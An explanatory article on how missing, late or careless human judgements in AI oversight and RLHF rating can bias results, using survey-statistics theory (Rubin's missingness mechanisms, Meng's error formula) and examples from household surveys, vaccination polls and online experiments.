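# AI oversight when the human does not answer, answers late or answers a different question

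## What a missing answer is and when it can be ignored

In human oversight of artificial intelligence, people judge what an AI system produces or does, and their judgements shape its training or decide what it may do next. An overseer is a person whose judgement the system relies on, such as a rater, reviewer, approver or operator. Most oversight schemes are designed on the assumption that the overseer answers when asked. Often the overseer declines, leaves halfway, replies too late or clicks "approve" without reading. Since the 1970s, statisticians and econometricians have worked out when such gaps are harmless and when they distort a result. Their work began with surveys and medical studies but applies to AI with little change.

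During training, overseers rate a model's outputs or compare them with one another. Reward learning means inferring from such feedback what a system should pursue. In its usual form for language models, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a number for how good the response is. If the feedback consists of ratings, the reward model learns to predict the rating. Pairwise comparisons contain no such number, so developers have to infer one. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain, they usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ for prompt $x$ depends only on the difference between two hidden rewards:

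$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time, and a response whose reward is one unit higher wins about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the rewards to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Adding ten to every reward would not change these probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between rewards. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce responses with high predicted reward, with a penalty for moving far from its starting point.

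Once a system is in use, overseers approve or correct its actions. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents (systems that carry out chains of actions, such as running code or making purchases), lists several roles a person may have: approving a plan, confirming a transaction, monitoring a stream, intervening midway, and inspecting the finished work. These roles differ in the information available and the delay involved. Someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong argument in a low-level command. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that checking only the finished work is also insufficient, because it misses some errors and some actions cannot be undone. Yet nobody can approve every step of a long chain. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore recommends human decisions at defined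 points, matched to the risk of the action, and looser approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable. Under this scheme, many actions deliberately receive no individual verdict, and those that do are riskier than the rest.

### Absent, late and altered answers

Non-response is the absence of a requested judgement, whether the overseer refused, gave up or ran out of time. Statisticians separate unit non-response, where a person provides nothing, from item non-response, where a participant skips a question. Attrition, the loss of people who have already begun, falls between the two. Unit and item non-response can both be high in the same survey. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, report that about a third of households did not respond to the US Current Population Survey in July 2025, and that its income questions have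 item non-response above 40%. Someone who skips one item has usually answered others, and those answers may help to predict the missing one, but for someone who never responds, the organiser has only what they knew beforehand.

Reward learning has had item non-response from early on. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) assumed "a human overseer who can express preferences" between two short clips of an agent's behaviour. Raters could pick a clip, call the two equal or report that they could not compare them, and the researchers left the incomparable pairs out of the database. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset of comparisons, annotators could mark "neither response is valid" when both were so bad that picking a winner was pointless. The cause of the missing preference is obvious here, but the Bradley–Terry formula cannot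 represent it, because the formula uses only the difference in reward between two responses, which can be the same for two terrible responses as for two excellent ones.

An answer that arrives after the system has acted counts as missing for that decision, although it may still be useful for training. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) includes an "escalate" step that suspends an agent until a human or another authority responds. A slow approver then delays the work, and an absent one halts it indefinitely unless the designers add a fallback, which is what the system does when no human answers in time. Deadlines can also skew the record of answers, because if reviewers need longer for difficult cases, those cases are the first to drop out.

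An altered response is a judgement that someone gave but that does not answer the question asked. A reflexive approval is the clearest example. Altered responses are harder to find than absent ones because they leave no gap in the data. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes annotators who are unsure but must enter a rating, which may then reflect no preference at all. It advises developers to offer an "unsure" or "cannot judge" option, to track its use and not to penalise it. This replaces an altered response with what statisticians call item non-response, which is better because an analyst can count it.

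*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) also raises the possibility that a rater's state at the time could shift the label. Standard RLHF instead treats disagreement among raters as noise around a fixed preference. Outsiders have little data to test the idea with, because available datasets typically contain prompts, responses and labels but often lack detailed logs of how tasks reached raters. Christiano and colleagues allowed for error by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers uniformly at random. This accounts for slips that favour neither response, but would not account for a rater who always picks the shorter response when tired.

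### The three mechanisms

The standard vocabulary for missing data comes from the statistician Donald Rubin, who asked in *Inference and Missing Data* (1976) when an analyst may ignore the process that causes data to be missing. To state his answer exactly, let $y$ stand for all the values, observed or not, and $m$ for the pattern of which values are missing. A missingness model $g_\phi(m \mid y)$ is the probability of each pattern given the values, and its parameter $\phi$ describes how readily people respond.

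Answers are missing completely at random if $g_\phi(m \mid y)$ is the same for every $y$, as when a coin toss decides who is asked. They are missing at random if $g_\phi(m \mid y)$ can depend on the values visible under $m$ but not on the hidden ones, so that any two versions of $y$ with the same visible values give $m$ the same probability. Despite the name, the chance of a gap can then differ greatly between groups, as long as recorded facts account for the difference. Answers are missing not at random if the chance of a gap depends on the missing answer itself, even after allowing for everything recorded.

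The term "missing completely at random" came later. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, point out that Rubin's paper does not contain it. Rubin paired "missing at random" with a second condition, "observed at random", and the two together amount to "missing completely at random". They also found that later authors had switched between two versions of "missing at random". Rubin's original version concerns only the pattern of gaps that actually occurred, while the stronger version covers every pattern that could have occurred.

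### One thousand answers

Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, of which 800 are good. Its developer does not know the share of good answers and wants to estimate it from human reviews. Half the answers are to easy questions and half to hard ones, and the developer has a record of which is which.

If 500 answers are chosen for review by coin flip, about 400 of them will be good. The estimate is then 80%, give or take sampling error, and the developer loses only precision.

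Suppose instead that the reviewers choose which answers to review. In one case they choose by difficulty, taking 80% of the easy answers and 20% of the hard ones. In another they choose by whether they have a complaint, commenting on every bad answer and a quarter of the good ones.

| | All answers | Good | Reviewed, chosen by difficulty | Good among these | Reviewed, chosen by complaint | Good among these |
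|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 500 | 480 | 400 | 384 | 140 | 120 |
| Hard | 500 | 320 | 100 | 64 | 260 | 80 |
| Total | 1,000 | 800 | 500 | 448 | 400 | 200 |

With reviews chosen by difficulty, 448 of the 500 reviewed answers are judged good, or 89.6%. This estimate is too high because of non-response bias, the error that arises when judged cases differ from unjudged ones. The developer can correct it by reweighting by difficulty. Reviewers found 96% of easy answers and 64% of hard ones good, and each kind makes up half of the total, so the reweighted estimate is 80%. This works because the judgments are missing at random given difficulty.

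When people review answers mainly to complain, only 200 of the 400 reviewed answers look good, or 50%. Correcting for difficulty as before gives 86% for easy answers, 31% for hard ones and 58% overall, which is still far too low. The correction falls short because bad answers are four times as likely to be reviewed as good ones at each level of difficulty, so the missing reviews are "missing not at random".

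### What "ignorable" permits

Missing answers are ignorable when an analyst can estimate the quantity of interest correctly without modelling why they are missing. Rubin gave two conditions for this in likelihood-based inference, which judges parameter values by how probable they make the observed data. The data must be missing at random, and the parameters that govern missingness must be distinct from the parameters $\theta$ of the data, so that fixing one set does not restrict the other. In a Bayesian analysis, the two sets must also have independent prior distributions.

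The proof takes one line. The full likelihood averages over the unseen values, and if the gaps are missing at random, $g_\phi$ does not vary with those values and so comes out of the integral:

$$\int f_\theta(y)\, g_\phi(m \mid y)\, dy_{\text{mis}} \;=\; g_\phi(m \mid y_{\text{obs}}) \int f_\theta(y)\, dy_{\text{mis}}$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model of the data, and $y_{\text{obs}}$ and $y_{\text{mis}}$ are the seen and unseen values. Everything about $\theta$ sits in the last factor. For the reviews chosen by difficulty, with $\theta_E$ and $\theta_H$ as the shares of good answers among easy and hard questions and $\phi_E$ and $\phi_H$ as the chances of review, the likelihood is

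$$\phi_E^{400}(1-\phi_E)^{100}\,\phi_H^{100}(1-\phi_H)^{400} \;\times\; \theta_E^{384}(1-\theta_E)^{16}\,\theta_H^{64}(1-\theta_H)^{36}$$

The second part peaks at 96% and 64% whatever the reviewers' habits were.

The developer may leave out a model of the reviewers here but still has to include difficulty, and the raw figure of 89.6% is as wrong as before. Seaman and colleagues worry that practitioners take "ignorable" to mean they can generally forget that data are missing. They also show that inference about how likelihood estimates behave over repeated samples needs the stronger version of "missing at random". Rubin's conditions are the weakest general ones under which ignoring the missingness mechanism always gives correct results, but there are exceptions in particular cases. *Missing Data Assumptions* (Little, 2021) includes an example in which an analyst can ignore the mechanism although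 the data are not missing at random.

The reviews chosen by complaint do not allow this separation. Let $\theta$ be the share of good answers, and $\phi_G$ and $\phi_B$ the chances that a good and a bad answer draw a comment. The likelihood is

$$(\theta\phi_G)^{200}\,\big[(1-\theta)\phi_B\big]^{200}\,\big[\theta(1-\phi_G)+(1-\theta)(1-\phi_B)\big]^{600}$$

The last bracket, for the 600 answers without comment, depends on both the quality of the answers and the reviewers' habits. In truth, 80% of the answers are good, and reviewers comment on a quarter of the good ones and all of the bad ones. These values fit the counts perfectly, but the counts would fit equally well if half the answers were good and reviewers commented on 40% of each kind. Collecting more answers reviewed the same way, however many, would not show which explanation is correct.

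### An assumption the data cannot confirm

The choice between mechanisms therefore rests mostly on argument. Little concedes, in a line that Dominitz and Manski quote, that "we usually cannot tell from the observed data whether or not MAR applies" (MAR means missing at random). Mathur, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also stress, in *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random*, that the label applies to a set of variables rather than to a dataset as such. If the developer had kept no record of difficulty, the reviews chosen by difficulty would count as missing not at random, because a good answer would have a 56% chance of review and a bad one 26%, and no recorded variable would explain the difference.

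Adjusting for more recorded variables does not always make missing answers safer to ignore. Rubin argued in 1977 that each added background variable should make an analyst more confident. Manski has long replied that no general result supports this, and that gaps can be missing at random given a short list of variables but not given a longer one. Mathur and colleagues agree with Manski and explain why. Two hidden causes may both affect a recorded variable, one tied to the answer and the other to whether the answer is missing. Adjusting for that variable makes the two causes correlated, which links the answer to its own absence. In data from a Stockholm health survey on changes in sexual identity, their analysis indicated that income should be left out of the adjustment, and that including it pulled the estimated effects towards zero. They advise adjusting for fully recorded variables that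 causally affect the answer or its absence, and justifying the assumed mechanism from knowledge of the subject. For a developer, that would favour recording a question's difficulty or a reviewer's workload over adjusting for whatever is in the logs.

Dominitz and Manski would start by assuming nothing about the missing judgments. In the complaint case, the reviewers judged 40% of the answers and found half of those good. The true share of good answers could therefore be anywhere from 20%, if every unjudged answer were bad, to 80%, if every one were good. This range is as wide as the fraction of answers left unjudged, so a larger sample with the same response rate does not narrow it. Dominitz and Manski apply the method to polling for the 2024 US presidential election, where fewer than 1.4% of people responded. Support for Donald Trump was 54.4% among respondents, but without assumptions about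 everyone else, it could be anywhere between 0.7% and 99.4%. Assuming that judged and unjudged cases do not differ much narrows the range, but the result is only as good as the assumption. In the complaint case, a developer who assumed that the share of good answers differed by at most ten points between the two groups would get a range of 44% to 56%, which is far from the true share.

Other kinds of information do help. The developer could send a small random sample of the uncommented answers back for compulsory review, find that all of them are good, and estimate that 80% of all the answers are good. It would also be enough to know that reviewers comment on every bad answer, because then the 200 complaints cover all the bad answers and each silence counts as approval. An analyst who knows why answers are missing not at random can therefore use the silences as evidence, while one who ignores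 the reason risks being misled. The same reasoning applies when people train an agent with reward and punishment buttons, since there may be a pattern to when they press neither.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, try to learn users' preferences and the reasons for missing answers together. They use actions such as copying a chatbot's response. Users may like a response without copying it, and they copy factual answers far more readily than conversational ones. The method estimates both the preference and the response propensity, the probability that a given person answers a given request, and uses the two to work out how likely it is that an uncopied response pleased its reader. Their theorem shows that the result is unbiased if those estimated probabilities are correct, but the copying rate alone is not enough to determine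 them. A rate of 20% could mean that 80% of users are satisfied and a quarter of those copy, or that 40% are satisfied and half of those copy.

The same four questions therefore apply whenever an overseer is absent or inattentive, whether in a clinic, a car or a code editor: why the answer was missing or altered, what people could learn from its absence, what the system did in the meantime, and what helped.

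## Household surveys that fewer people answer

Government household surveys are useful for studying how missing answers affect an estimate, because statistical offices know whom they asked and can sometimes find the missing facts in other records, such as tax forms. Non-response to these surveys has risen for decades, and researchers still disagree about how much harm it has done.

### How far response has fallen

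The US unemployment rate comes from the Current Population Survey (CPS). Census Bureau interviewers try to reach about 60,000 households a month for the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). The response rate is the share of eligible households that complete an interview. *More than Missing Data* (Miller and Pitts, 2026) puts the response rate at 90% in 2013 and 82% in February 2020. It dropped to about 70% early in the pandemic, recovered to 79% by September 2020, and then fell by more than two points a year. After a federal government shutdown in autumn 2025, it reached 64% in November. By February 2026 it had recovered to about 66%, three points lower than before the shutdown.

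The shutdown shows how an ordinary administrative failure can cause non-response. A household normally spends four months in the CPS, eight months out and four more months in, and it gets a letter before each of the two rounds. Nobody sent letters before the November survey, so for two groups of new households the first contact was an interviewer at the door. The letters resumed in December, and by February the overall response rate looked in line with its long-term trend. Miller and Pitts found that this was partly because households that had joined before the shutdown were answering more than expected, which raised the average. Households that joined after it were below trend in 12 of 13 comparisons. The last of the earlier households leave the sample by January 2027.

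Britain's Labour Force Survey has fared worse. *Eroding Participation in Labor Force Surveys*, a 2026 International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper by Fotopoulou, Kejji and colleagues, cites a fall in the response rate from 79% in 1993 to 58% by 2008, with refusals making up nearly half of the non-response. By the third quarter of 2023 the rate was about 17%, and the Office for National Statistics suspended its headline estimates from the survey for some months. The office has since enlarged the sample and now gets considerably more responses, and the results agree better with other labour-market indicators. Part of the increase in responses comes from asking more households, which does not make any household more likely to respond.

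The IMF paper also compares 39 mostly rich countries between 2013 and 2019. In the 23 where taking part is voluntary, the average response rate fell by 8.3 percentage points, to 67.1%. In the 16 where the law requires an answer, it fell by 1.4 points, to 83.7%. In a regression, response rates fell by about 1.5 points a year in the countries with voluntary surveys, while the trend in those with compulsory surveys was not distinguishable from zero. The gap between the two groups therefore widened over time, whereas earlier research had treated it as fixed. The authors call this a correlation, since countries that can impose a mandate may also have more trusted governments or people who worry less about privacy.

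The general decline has many possible explanations. Fewer people have landlines, households are smaller and more often empty during the day, and people worry about scams and about what the government will do with their data. Some statistical offices have also cut return visits to save money. Fotopoulou and colleagues did not try to separate these causes, which operate together in most countries. The causes matter a great deal when estimating unemployment. People who miss the interviewer because they are at work are missing for a reason closely tied to their answer, which may not be true of people who dislike surveys.

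### Why a low response rate need not mean bias

Lower response makes the survey's estimates less precise. BLS's *Report to the Appropriations Committees on Modernizing the Current Population Survey* (2026) notes that the sample is the same size as in 1981, and that one respondent now represents about 3,500 people, up from 2,100 twenty years ago. A net change of fewer than 50 responses could move the unemployment rate by a tenth of a percentage point. A monthly change that the survey could once detect immediately now takes two months of data to confirm.

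A low response rate does not necessarily bias a survey. If the people who answer resemble those who do not, an estimate from a tenth of the sample is noisy but right on average. BLS warns that response rates are a poor guide to non-response bias, citing a 2008 meta-analysis by Groves and Peytcheva. The bias depends on how strongly people's likelihood of responding is correlated with the answers they would give, and the statistician Xiao-Li Meng has given an exact formula for the resulting error.

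Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, considers a population of $N$ people, of whom $n$ answer, so that the fraction answering is $f = n/N$. Let $G$ be a person's answer, whether or not anyone ever hears it, and let $R$ be 1 if the person answers and 0 otherwise. The mean among those who answered is the population average of $RG$ divided by the population average of $R$. Subtracting the true mean gives

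$$\bar G_n - \bar G_N \;=\; \frac{E(RG)}{E(R)} - E(G) \;=\; \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(R,G)}{E(R)} \;=\; \frac{\rho\,\sqrt{f(1-f)}\;\sigma}{f} \;=\; \rho\,\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}\;\sigma$$

where $E$ is an average over the whole population, $\rho$ is the correlation between answering and the answer, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the answers. The third step uses two facts: a covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, and a yes-or-no variable with mean $f$ has standard deviation $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$. Nothing here depends on a model or on a theory of why people stay silent. If $\rho$ is zero, the error is zero at any response rate.

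The 1,000 assistant answers described earlier can be used to check this. When reviewers commented mainly to complain, they reviewed 40% of the answers and rated half of those good, but 80% of all the answers were good. The correlation between being reviewed and being good is −0.61, the square-root term is 1.22 and the standard deviation is 0.4. Their product is an error of −30 points, which matches the gap between 50% and 80%.

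Correlations in real surveys are far smaller, but the square root can be very large. To see how much a sample is really worth, compare its squared error with that of a simple random sample of size $m$, which is about $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives

$$m \;\approx\; \frac{f}{1-f} \times \frac{1}{\rho^2}$$

This is the effective sample size. Meng's example is the 2016 US presidential election. About 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, had told pollsters whom they would vote for, and the correlation between responding and supporting Donald Trump was about −0.005. With $f = 0.01$, the formula gives 0.0101 divided by 0.000025, or about 400, so the 2.3 million answers were as accurate as about 400 random ones. On a question that splits people evenly, the error is 2.5 points, while the usual formula for a sample of 2.3 million gives a margin of less than a tenth of a point.

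The table shows the effect of the same 0.005 correlation at different response rates, for an evenly split question in a population of 230 million.

| Share answering | Number of answers | $\sqrt{(1-f)/f}$ | Error, in points | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 207,000,000 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 360,000 |
| 66% | 152,000,000 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 78,000 |
| 1% | 2,300,000 | 9.95 | 2.5 | 400 |
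| 0.1% | 230,000 | 31.6 | 7.9 | 40 |

Genuine random sampling avoids this because it keeps $\rho$ very close to zero, typically around $1/\sqrt{N}$, which shrinks as the population grows. Meng compares it to tasting soup, where one spoonful is enough for a pot of any size if the cook has stirred well. When people select themselves, $\rho$ no longer shrinks as the population grows, and the error grows relative to the stated margin. The 2016 data fit this pattern. On average, the more voters a state had, the further its actual Trump vote lay outside the survey's confidence interval.

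For the CPS, the relevant $f$ is the share answering among the households the Census Bureau asks, now about two thirds. The survey also reaches only a tiny part of the population, but the 1% row does not apply to it because the Bureau picks households at random, so those it never asks are missing completely at random. With $f$ at two thirds, a correlation of 0.005 would shift an unemployment rate of 4.3% by less than a tenth of a percentage point, before any weighting. A shift of 0.3 percentage points would require a correlation of about 0.02. Still, the fall in the response rate from 90% to 66% has roughly doubled the error that any given correlation causes.

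All such calculations have two limits. The formula assumes that recorded answers are accurate, so it does not cover cases such as a respondent naming a candidate to get off the phone. Nobody can compute $\rho$ from the respondents alone, because it also depends on what the nonrespondents would have answered. Meng could estimate it only because the election later showed the actual vote shares.

### The vaccination surveys of 2021

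COVID-19 vaccination provided another such test, because health authorities counted the doses. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, including Meng, *Nature*, 2021) compared three surveys of American adults with those counts. One, which Facebook offered to its users on behalf of Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi group, received about 250,000 responses a week. The Census Bureau's online Household Pulse Survey received about 75,000 every two weeks, and a panel run by the news site Axios and the polling firm Ipsos received about 1,000 a week.

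By May 2021 about 60% of adults had received a first dose. The Facebook survey overestimated this share by 17 percentage points and the Household Pulse by 14, both with tiny margins of error. The small panel, recruited by random sampling of addresses, gave reliable estimates. The official counts were imperfect, but even allowing for a 5% error in them, the Facebook survey was at least 14 points too high.

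Under Meng's formula, a small correlation between whether people respond and what they would answer can produce a large error. The Facebook respondents were about 0.1% of American adults, so the square root in the formula is about 32. With a standard deviation of 0.49, a 17-point error corresponds to a correlation of only 0.011 and an effective sample size of about 8. Bradley and colleagues likewise conclude that 250,000 responses can be no more accurate than a random sample of 10. The Household Pulse had a lower correlation, around 0.005, but its respondents were also a smaller share of the population, so its effective sample size is about 12.

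Yang, Dempsey and colleagues repeated the exercise for India in *Exploring the Big Data Paradox* (2024). They compared the international version of the Facebook survey, and a much smaller probability survey by the polling organisation CVoter, with the national vaccination register. The larger survey was again less accurate, with an average error of 37 points, but the smaller one's average error was still 14 points despite random selection.

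Yang and colleagues also found that the large survey's effective sample size was greater for changes over time, and for the difference between men and women, than for the overall level of vaccination. If a survey overstates uptake by a similar amount every week, most of the error cancels when an analyst subtracts one week's figure from the next. This is a valid argument for big self-selected samples, but it holds only if the kind of people who answer stays much the same. That can change quickly, as the pandemic and the 2025 shutdown showed.

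### Are American economic statistics biased?

These were mostly surveys with very low response rates and little control over who took part. People disagree about whether the much better-run economic surveys now have a similar problem. In Brookings' *Why did people stop responding to federal economic surveys?*, Johnson, Meinhardt and Sabelhaus ask whether falling response rates are bringing new biases into the best-known statistics, and answer "Probably not."

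The Brookings paper relies mainly on the government's own checks. Since 2006, federal guidelines have called for agencies to plan a study of non-response bias whenever they expect a response rate below 80%, and the studies that followed found little bias. The paper also cites one estimate that bias may not appear until the response rate falls below 30%. Agencies already correct for the most obvious differences, too. For example, young people are less likely to respond and more likely to be unemployed, so the CPS gives extra weight to those who do respond.

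Research on the unemployment rate mostly supports them. In *Incorporating Administrative Data in Survey Weights*, Eggleston, Gonzalez and colleagues (2024) reweighted the CPS with government records and concluded that any bias is about as large as the rate's typical margin of error, which Johnson, Meinhardt and Sabelhaus put at 0.3 points either way. A bias of that size is still a concern because it does not average out from month to month, as sampling errors tend to.

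Other researchers have used the rotating design of the CPS to study people who answer in some months but not others. Bernhardt, Munro and Wolcott used the employment status of such households in the months around a gap to estimate their status in the missing month. They found that rising refusals had little effect on the unemployment rate but had lowered measured labour force participation, enough to account for 10% of its reported decline between 2000 and 2020. By contrast, Miller and Pitts report that *Masking Real Unemployment* (Cai and Baker, 2021), which used data for 2003 to 2019, found that people who had reported being unemployed or out of the labour force were more likely to be missing later. This would make the official unemployment rate too low. Non-response among young Black men was about 30%, against 13% overall.

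The two results are hard to reconcile. If refusals lower measured participation, people who refuse must be more likely than others to be in the labour force, but Cai and Baker found that people outside it are missing from the survey more often. One possible reason is that the first result covers only refusals, while Cai and Baker's covers absence for any reason. Neither method provides information about households that never answer.

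Income is a clearer case of non-response biasing a survey. The Census Bureau's *Using Administrative Data to Evaluate Nonresponse Bias* (2025) linked the addresses in the annual income supplement to the CPS with tax records of earnings, both for those who answered and for those who did not. The usual weights dealt with non-response well enough in the surveys of 2017 to 2019, when correcting them with the linked records made no significant difference to median income or poverty. Since 2020 the survey has overstated household incomes by 2% to 3% and understated poverty by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points. In 2025 it overstated median income among Hispanic households by 3.8%, though the overstatement a year earlier was not statistically significant. A notice carried by Newsroom America in September 2026 reports the Bureau's latest finding that the bias continues.

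Johnson, Meinhardt and Sabelhaus acknowledge this result and point out that the Bureau released corrected weights. But the result weakens their general argument, because the response rate explains so little of what happened. The supplement's weighted response rate fell from 69% in 2019 to 62% in 2025. In Meng's formula, that raises the square root from 0.67 to 0.78, far too little to turn a negligible bias into one of 2% or 3%. The mix of people who answered must have changed. A rule of thumb such as "no bias above 30%" would not have detected this, and neither would a study from before 2020.

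The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, is also concerned about the age of the evidence. GAO's *Federal Statistics* (2026) examined the two surveys behind the monthly jobs report, the CPS and a survey of employers. The employer survey's response rate fell from 62% to 42% between 2015 and 2025. GAO agreed that studies had found limited bias in the unemployment rate, but noted that none covered the period after 2021. Twelve of the 14 experts it interviewed considered the jobs report accurate enough for policy and business decisions.

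GAO mainly criticized the agencies for telling the public so little of what they knew. Until July 2025, the BLS web page on CPS response did not list a 2024 Census study of bias during the pandemic, and the Census Bureau never released a 2022 comparison of respondents with non-respondents. For the employer survey, BLS had estimated non-response bias every year without publishing the results. Officials replied that research on households was still evolving and that they had trouble matching employers' survey responses to administrative records, so readers might draw the wrong conclusions. These are fair reasons for caution, but outsiders still have to rely largely on the agencies' word that there is no serious bias.

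BLS has commissioned a new bias study that should settle part of the argument, but it covers only employers. According to GAO, BLS said in July 2026 that it expected publication by the end of the year. For households, the Census Bureau had planned to release an analysis of 2020 to 2024 in May 2026, but the list in BLS's *CPS Response Rates*, updated on October 28, 2026, still contained no study more recent than January 2024. On present evidence, it is reasonable to say that nonresponse probably did not bias the unemployment rate up to 2021. Saying the same of later years is a guess, and saying it of income is wrong.

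### Remedies and what they assume

The standard correction for missing answers is weighting, which also corrected the reviews chosen by difficulty. It assumes that answers are missing at random given the characteristics used for the weights. In the income supplement, that assumption held for three years and then failed, and nothing in the survey's own data revealed the failure.

Eggleston and Lieberman (2024), in *Nonresponse and Coverage Bias in the Household Pulse Survey*, found that weighting appears to make the survey much more representative on the characteristics in government records. Its vaccination estimate was still off by 14 points, possibly because people who agree to a government survey are also more willing to accept a vaccine than others of the same age, education and race. In another household survey, on income and benefits, Census Bureau researchers found that weighting removed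 many differences but may have reversed the direction of the bias for some kinds of household.

Better records help because they describe the people who did not answer. The Census Bureau used tax data to find that households that did not respond earned less than those that did. The Dutch statistical office uses registers before interviews begin to oversample registered job seekers and young people and to vary how it contacts different groups. This still depends on the registers recording the traits that are related both to whether people respond and to what they would say.

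Payment targets the response rate directly. Switzerland gave vouchers to participants in its labour force survey, which seems to have slowed the decline in response until budget cuts ended the scheme in 2024. BLS piloted incentives in a 2025 field test. Payment is meant to bring in people unlike those who would have answered anyway, and Meng's formula shows why this matters. Raising response from 60% to 70% cuts the formula's square-root term from 0.82 to 0.65. If the vouchers appeal mostly to people who are already over-represented, and the correlation rises by more than a quarter, the estimate gets worse even though more people have answered.

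BLS and the Census Bureau plan to add an online questionnaire to the CPS, which might reach people who will not talk to an interviewer. But people may describe their search for work differently online than they would to an interviewer. To measure the difference, BLS wants to run a parallel survey of 45,000 households for about 18 months, as part of a plan costing about $60 million a year. GAO reports that the online option is due in 2027 but that funding constraints may delay it.

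Making a survey mandatory has the strongest record of raising response rates. Luxembourg did so in 2015, and its rate rose sharply and stayed up. Switzerland gained about 10 percentage points from a mandate in 2010 but abandoned the mandate two years later after a public backlash. A legal duty reaches people whatever their reason for not responding, but it relies on them to answer truthfully and with some care, and response rates don't measure whether they do.

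A more economical approach is to pursue only some of the people who did not answer, but to pursue them hard. Hansen and Hurwitz proposed this in *The Problem of Non-Response in Sample Surveys* (1946): send everyone a cheap questionnaire, draw a random subsample of those who do not return it, and send interviewers to them. Suppose an office asks 10,000 people in the labour force whether they are unemployed. Of these, 6,600 answer, and 4% of them are unemployed. The office picks 340 of the 3,400 others at random, obtains an answer from every one, and finds that 8% are unemployed. Each group then counts in proportion to its share of the original sample:

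$$0.66 \times 4\% + 0.34 \times 8\% \approx 5.4\%$$

The margin of error is about one point either way, twice that of the 6,600 easy answers alone, because each of the 340 stands for ten people. But the estimate is free of non-response bias, and the office doesn't need to know why people didn't answer. The Census Bureau's American Community Survey uses a version of this method, visiting in person a sample of the addresses that have not replied by post or online.

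Follow-up helps only if it gets answers. Pursuing reluctant people takes time and money, and the Current Population Survey has only about ten days each month to collect its data. More effort also does not always raise response rates. Fotopoulou and colleagues cite the European Social Survey, where rates kept falling although interviewers made more attempts to reach people.

For answers that are still missing, an office can fall back on the worst-case bounds of Dominitz and Manski. Without any follow-up, these bounds put the unemployment rate in the example between 2.6% and 36.6%, a range too wide to be useful for setting interest rates. If an analyst assumes that unemployment among nonrespondents is between half and three times the rate among respondents, the range narrows to between 3.3% and 6.7%. Anyone who finds that assumption too strong can substitute another and recalculate the range.

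Follow-up narrows the bounds without such an assumption. If 30% of the 340 people refuse the interviewer too, and 8% of the rest are unemployed, the office knows nothing about 10% of the sample instead of 34%. Leaving sampling error aside, the unemployment rate must then lie between 4.5% and 14.7%, so the 4% found among the willing respondents was too low.

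## Paid online workers who drop out or answer carelessly

Statistical offices choose whom to survey, but researchers who run experiments online mostly take whoever signs up. They then randomly assign participants to groups that get different tasks, so that the groups initially differ only by chance. Many recruit through Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a website where people do short tasks for small payments. AI developers also hire paid workers, often through similar sites or contractors, to rate and compare model outputs. A worker who gets bored can close the browser window or stay and answer without much thought.

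### When one group loses more people than the other

Zhou and Fishbach (2016), in *The pitfall of experimenting on the web*, ran standard social psychology experiments on MTurk, and between 30% and 50% of the participants dropped out before the end. In 2015, between 20% and 45% of the papers in three leading psychology journals included at least one MTurk study. CloudResearch's *Determining Completion Rate and Dropout Rate on Mechanical Turk* describes a review of 300 studies published in 2014, in which fewer than 5% of the papers using MTurk reported a completion rate.

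Zhou and Fishbach showed how dropout can distort an experiment by producing implausible results. In one experiment, people who had imagined applying eyeliner weighed about 23 pounds less than people who had imagined applying aftershave. Collins explains in *Thinking About Eyeliner Makes You Weigh Less* that many participants quit when they saw the task, and that women made up 43% of those who stayed in the eyeliner group but only 30% in the aftershave group. This 13-point difference accounts for only about 4 of the 23 pounds, since American men outweigh women by roughly 30 pounds on average. The rest must come from other differences between the people who stayed, or from chance.

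In another experiment, participants reported that recalling a few happy events took more effort than recalling many. Presumably those who struggled to think of many events dropped out, and those who remained found it easy.

A third result was more worrying because it sounded plausible. Zhou and Fishbach asked 198 people for their position on gun control, had half of them write an explanation of it, and then asked everyone again. Of those asked to write, 36% dropped out, most of them opponents of gun control, while nobody dropped out of the other group. This made writing an explanation appear to increase support for restrictions. Zhou and Fishbach could tell that most of the dropouts were opponents only because they had asked for people's positions before the writing task.

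The same thing could easily happen in a test of how to collect ratings. Suppose a developer wants to know whether raters score a chatbot differently when they have to write reasons. It splits 200 raters at random into two groups of 100 and requires reasons from one group. Each group has 50 quick raters, who give the chatbot 70 out of 100 on average, and 50 careful raters, who give it 30. Writing reasons changes nobody's score, but it takes careful raters much longer, and more of them quit.

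| | Average score | Start in each group | Finish, scores only | Finish, scores with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick raters | 70 | 50 | 50 | 45 |
| Careful raters | 30 | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| All raters | 50 | 100 | 100 | 65 |

The group that gave only scores averages 50, and the 65 people who finished the version that also asked for reasons average 57.7. The developer concludes that giving reasons raises ratings by almost 8 points. Random assignment made the groups similar at the start, but the developer is comparing only the people who finished, and they may differ between the two versions.

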